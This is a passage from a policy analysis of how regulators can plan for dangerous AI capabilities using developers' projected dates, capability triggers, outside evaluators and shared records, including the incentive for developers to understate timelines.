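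| Policy | Ready in month | Average months idle | Average months unprepared | Total cost, in units of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare at once | 0 | 34.0 | 0 | 34 |
| Use the decision rule | 16 | 18.3 | 0.3 | 21 |
| Trust the developer's date | 24 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Correct the date to the median | 30 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 49 |
| Triple the developer's date | 72 | 0.7 | 38.7 | 349 |

An agency that corrects the bias in a developer's date and then acts on the corrected date does worse than one that simply believes the developer, because the developer's optimism makes up, by luck, for some of the caution the agency left out. Trusting the developer's date for a safeguard in the same way would leave the public exposed most of the time.

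Tripling the date does very badly here, but a sceptic could also use the decision rule, which makes for a fairer comparison. A sceptic who assumes a median ratio of 3 would be ready in month 38. If the true ratio is 1.25, the cost is 88C, compared with 21C for the best possible plan. An agency that assumes 1.25 when the true ratio is 3 is ready far too early, at a cost of 66C, compared with 51C for the best plan. Discounting too heavily therefore multiplies the cost by about four, while discounting too lightly adds about 30 percent. An official who can't decide between two reference classes for a dangerous capability should use the one with the shorter delays. This argument depends on L being much larger than C. Someone who thinks that being unprepared would do little harm, or that early rules would do a lot of damage, should assume a ratio closer to the sceptic's.

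The third position is to ignore dates and rely on triggers. A trigger is a measured event that brings a duty into force. The Code uses triggers for most of its duties. Developers must have stronger safeguards once a model reaches a tier, and they run quick tests at points they choose in advance. METR's template suggests running these tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and before a model gets new tools or more staff get access to it.

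Triggers have a large advantage for duties that fall on developers, because nobody has to comply with a rule for a system that doesn't exist, and a developer gains nothing by misstating a date. But an agency that waits for the trigger before it starts preparing is unprepared for as long as preparation takes. If that is 12 months and the trigger is the arrival of the capability itself, the cost in this example is 12 × 9C = 108C, about five times the cost of using the decision rule. An earlier trigger could do better, but to beat the rule's 21C it would have to give at least 9.6 months' warning.

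Whether it can do that depends on the pace of progress. If the length of hacking challenge a model can manage doubles every four months, a warning set at one-hour challenges comes three doublings, or 12 months, before METR's eight-hour tier. If progress then became twice as fast, the warning would shrink to six months and the cost would rise to 54C. So a warning trigger works worst when progress speeds up, which is when the agency most needs it.

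Whether a trigger is met also depends on what it measures. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under California's threshold for training operations. Tests of a model's abilities avoid that problem but can miss some abilities. OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. Its framework leaves the timing of its quick tests fairly open. They may follow the release of an updated model or a suspicion within the company that the risk has materially changed.

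An agency can use projected dates to decide when to hire and triggers to decide when a developer's duties begin. It can also revise the date as evidence comes in. If the capability hasn't arrived by the end of month 16, the median estimate moves only from 30 months to 32, so one year without it is no reason to dismiss the testers.

### What better evidence is worth

An agency can also use the decision rule to work out how much to pay for better information. Halving sigma from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the expected cost from about 21C to 11.5C. If idle testers and computers cost $2 million a month, evidence that narrowed the range that much would be worth almost $20 million, enough to hire many evaluators.

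Some of that evidence is in the company's internal records, such as schedules, chip orders and the dates of planned training runs. The developer uses these records itself, so its staff have less reason to distort them than a public forecast. Under the Code, signatories give European officials a general description of how they plan to develop a model over the following six months. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets but makes them keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator with the power to obtain that text could check whether a safeguard date had any basis at the time.

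Independent evaluators can establish how close a model currently is to the next tier. Under the Code, signatories have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. Developers also accept some role for evaluators. Anthropic, for example, lists catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators among the functions that a federal law might take over from the states. But evaluators test existing models, so an agency still needs someone to estimate a date from a series of test results.

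Outside forecasters can do that, though many of their questions depend on the developer's own decisions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 78 percent chance that Anthropic will make a formal determination about its next level of safeguards by May 2027. FutureSearch gives substantial weight to the risk reports that Anthropic is likely to publish, because they would give Anthropic an occasion to record such a decision.

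Asking more developers helps less when their errors are correlated, as they likely are, because developers use similar chips and methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff. Suppose five developers each say 24 months. If their errors were independent, averaging the estimates would cut sigma from 0.5 to 0.22, and the agency could wait until month 22 to be ready. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, sigma falls only to 0.46, and the agency still has to be ready by about month 17. The Code lets signatories base their estimates on forecasts they produce together, which could raise the correlation. An agency could ask each developer to file its own estimate before seeing anyone else's.

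With a group of developers, the agency has to be ready for the fastest one. If the five arrive independently, each with a median of 30 months, there is a 10 percent chance that at least one arrives by month 11. If their timelines move together, the date with a 10 percent chance of a first arrival stays close to month 16. An official who isn't sure how closely the timelines are linked should plan for a date between the two.

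Regulators could also pool their records. The Code's drafters assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face its strictest duties, so no single agency will have many projected dates to check against what happened. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators could use the same platform to share each developer's projections and the actual results, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

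### Developers that report late dates

So far the developer's bias has been towards early dates, but it may be towards late dates in a filing that brings duties. Under the Code, a developer must act before going further if a model's risks are unacceptable or will foreseeably become so soon. A company that estimates it will pass the next tier in four months is therefore close to admitting that it owes stronger safeguards now, whereas an estimate of 24 months would give it more time. It might also be slow to run tests that would point to an earlier date.

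If such a company usually took 14 months when it had projected 24, the median delay ratio would be about 0.6, and the agency should be ready in month 8 instead of month 16. Applying the 1.25 ratio from the company's public forecasts would move the estimate later when it should move earlier. Regulators therefore need separate records of a company's public and confidential dates, even for the same system.

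The quickest check is to compare what a developer tells different audiences. If it tells investors 12 months and the regulator 24, the true date may well lie between them, since it wants to impress investors and reassure the regulator. The agency can ask for an explanation and, until it gets a good one, plan from the earlier date. This takes little effort and gives companies a reason to keep their stories consistent. It won't work on a company that gives everyone the same late date, although doing so would make it harder for the company to raise money.

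Penalties alone are unlikely to deter understatement. In New York the penalty will be up to $1 million for a first violation, which can include a false or misleading statement about the company's safety framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. A few months' delay in a duty could be worth far more to a company with billions in revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state set up a team in November to bring such cases. To win a case over a projected date, the team would probably have to show that the company did not believe the date, which is another reason to want the internal schedules. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have concluded that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to what the companies do.

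A regulator can also make the estimate matter less by having a developer's duties begin when outside evaluators find that a model has passed a test. Forecasting a late date then doesn't postpone those duties, so the developer has little to gain by skewing the forecast. The agency can use the forecast to decide when to hire, which is all it needs one for.
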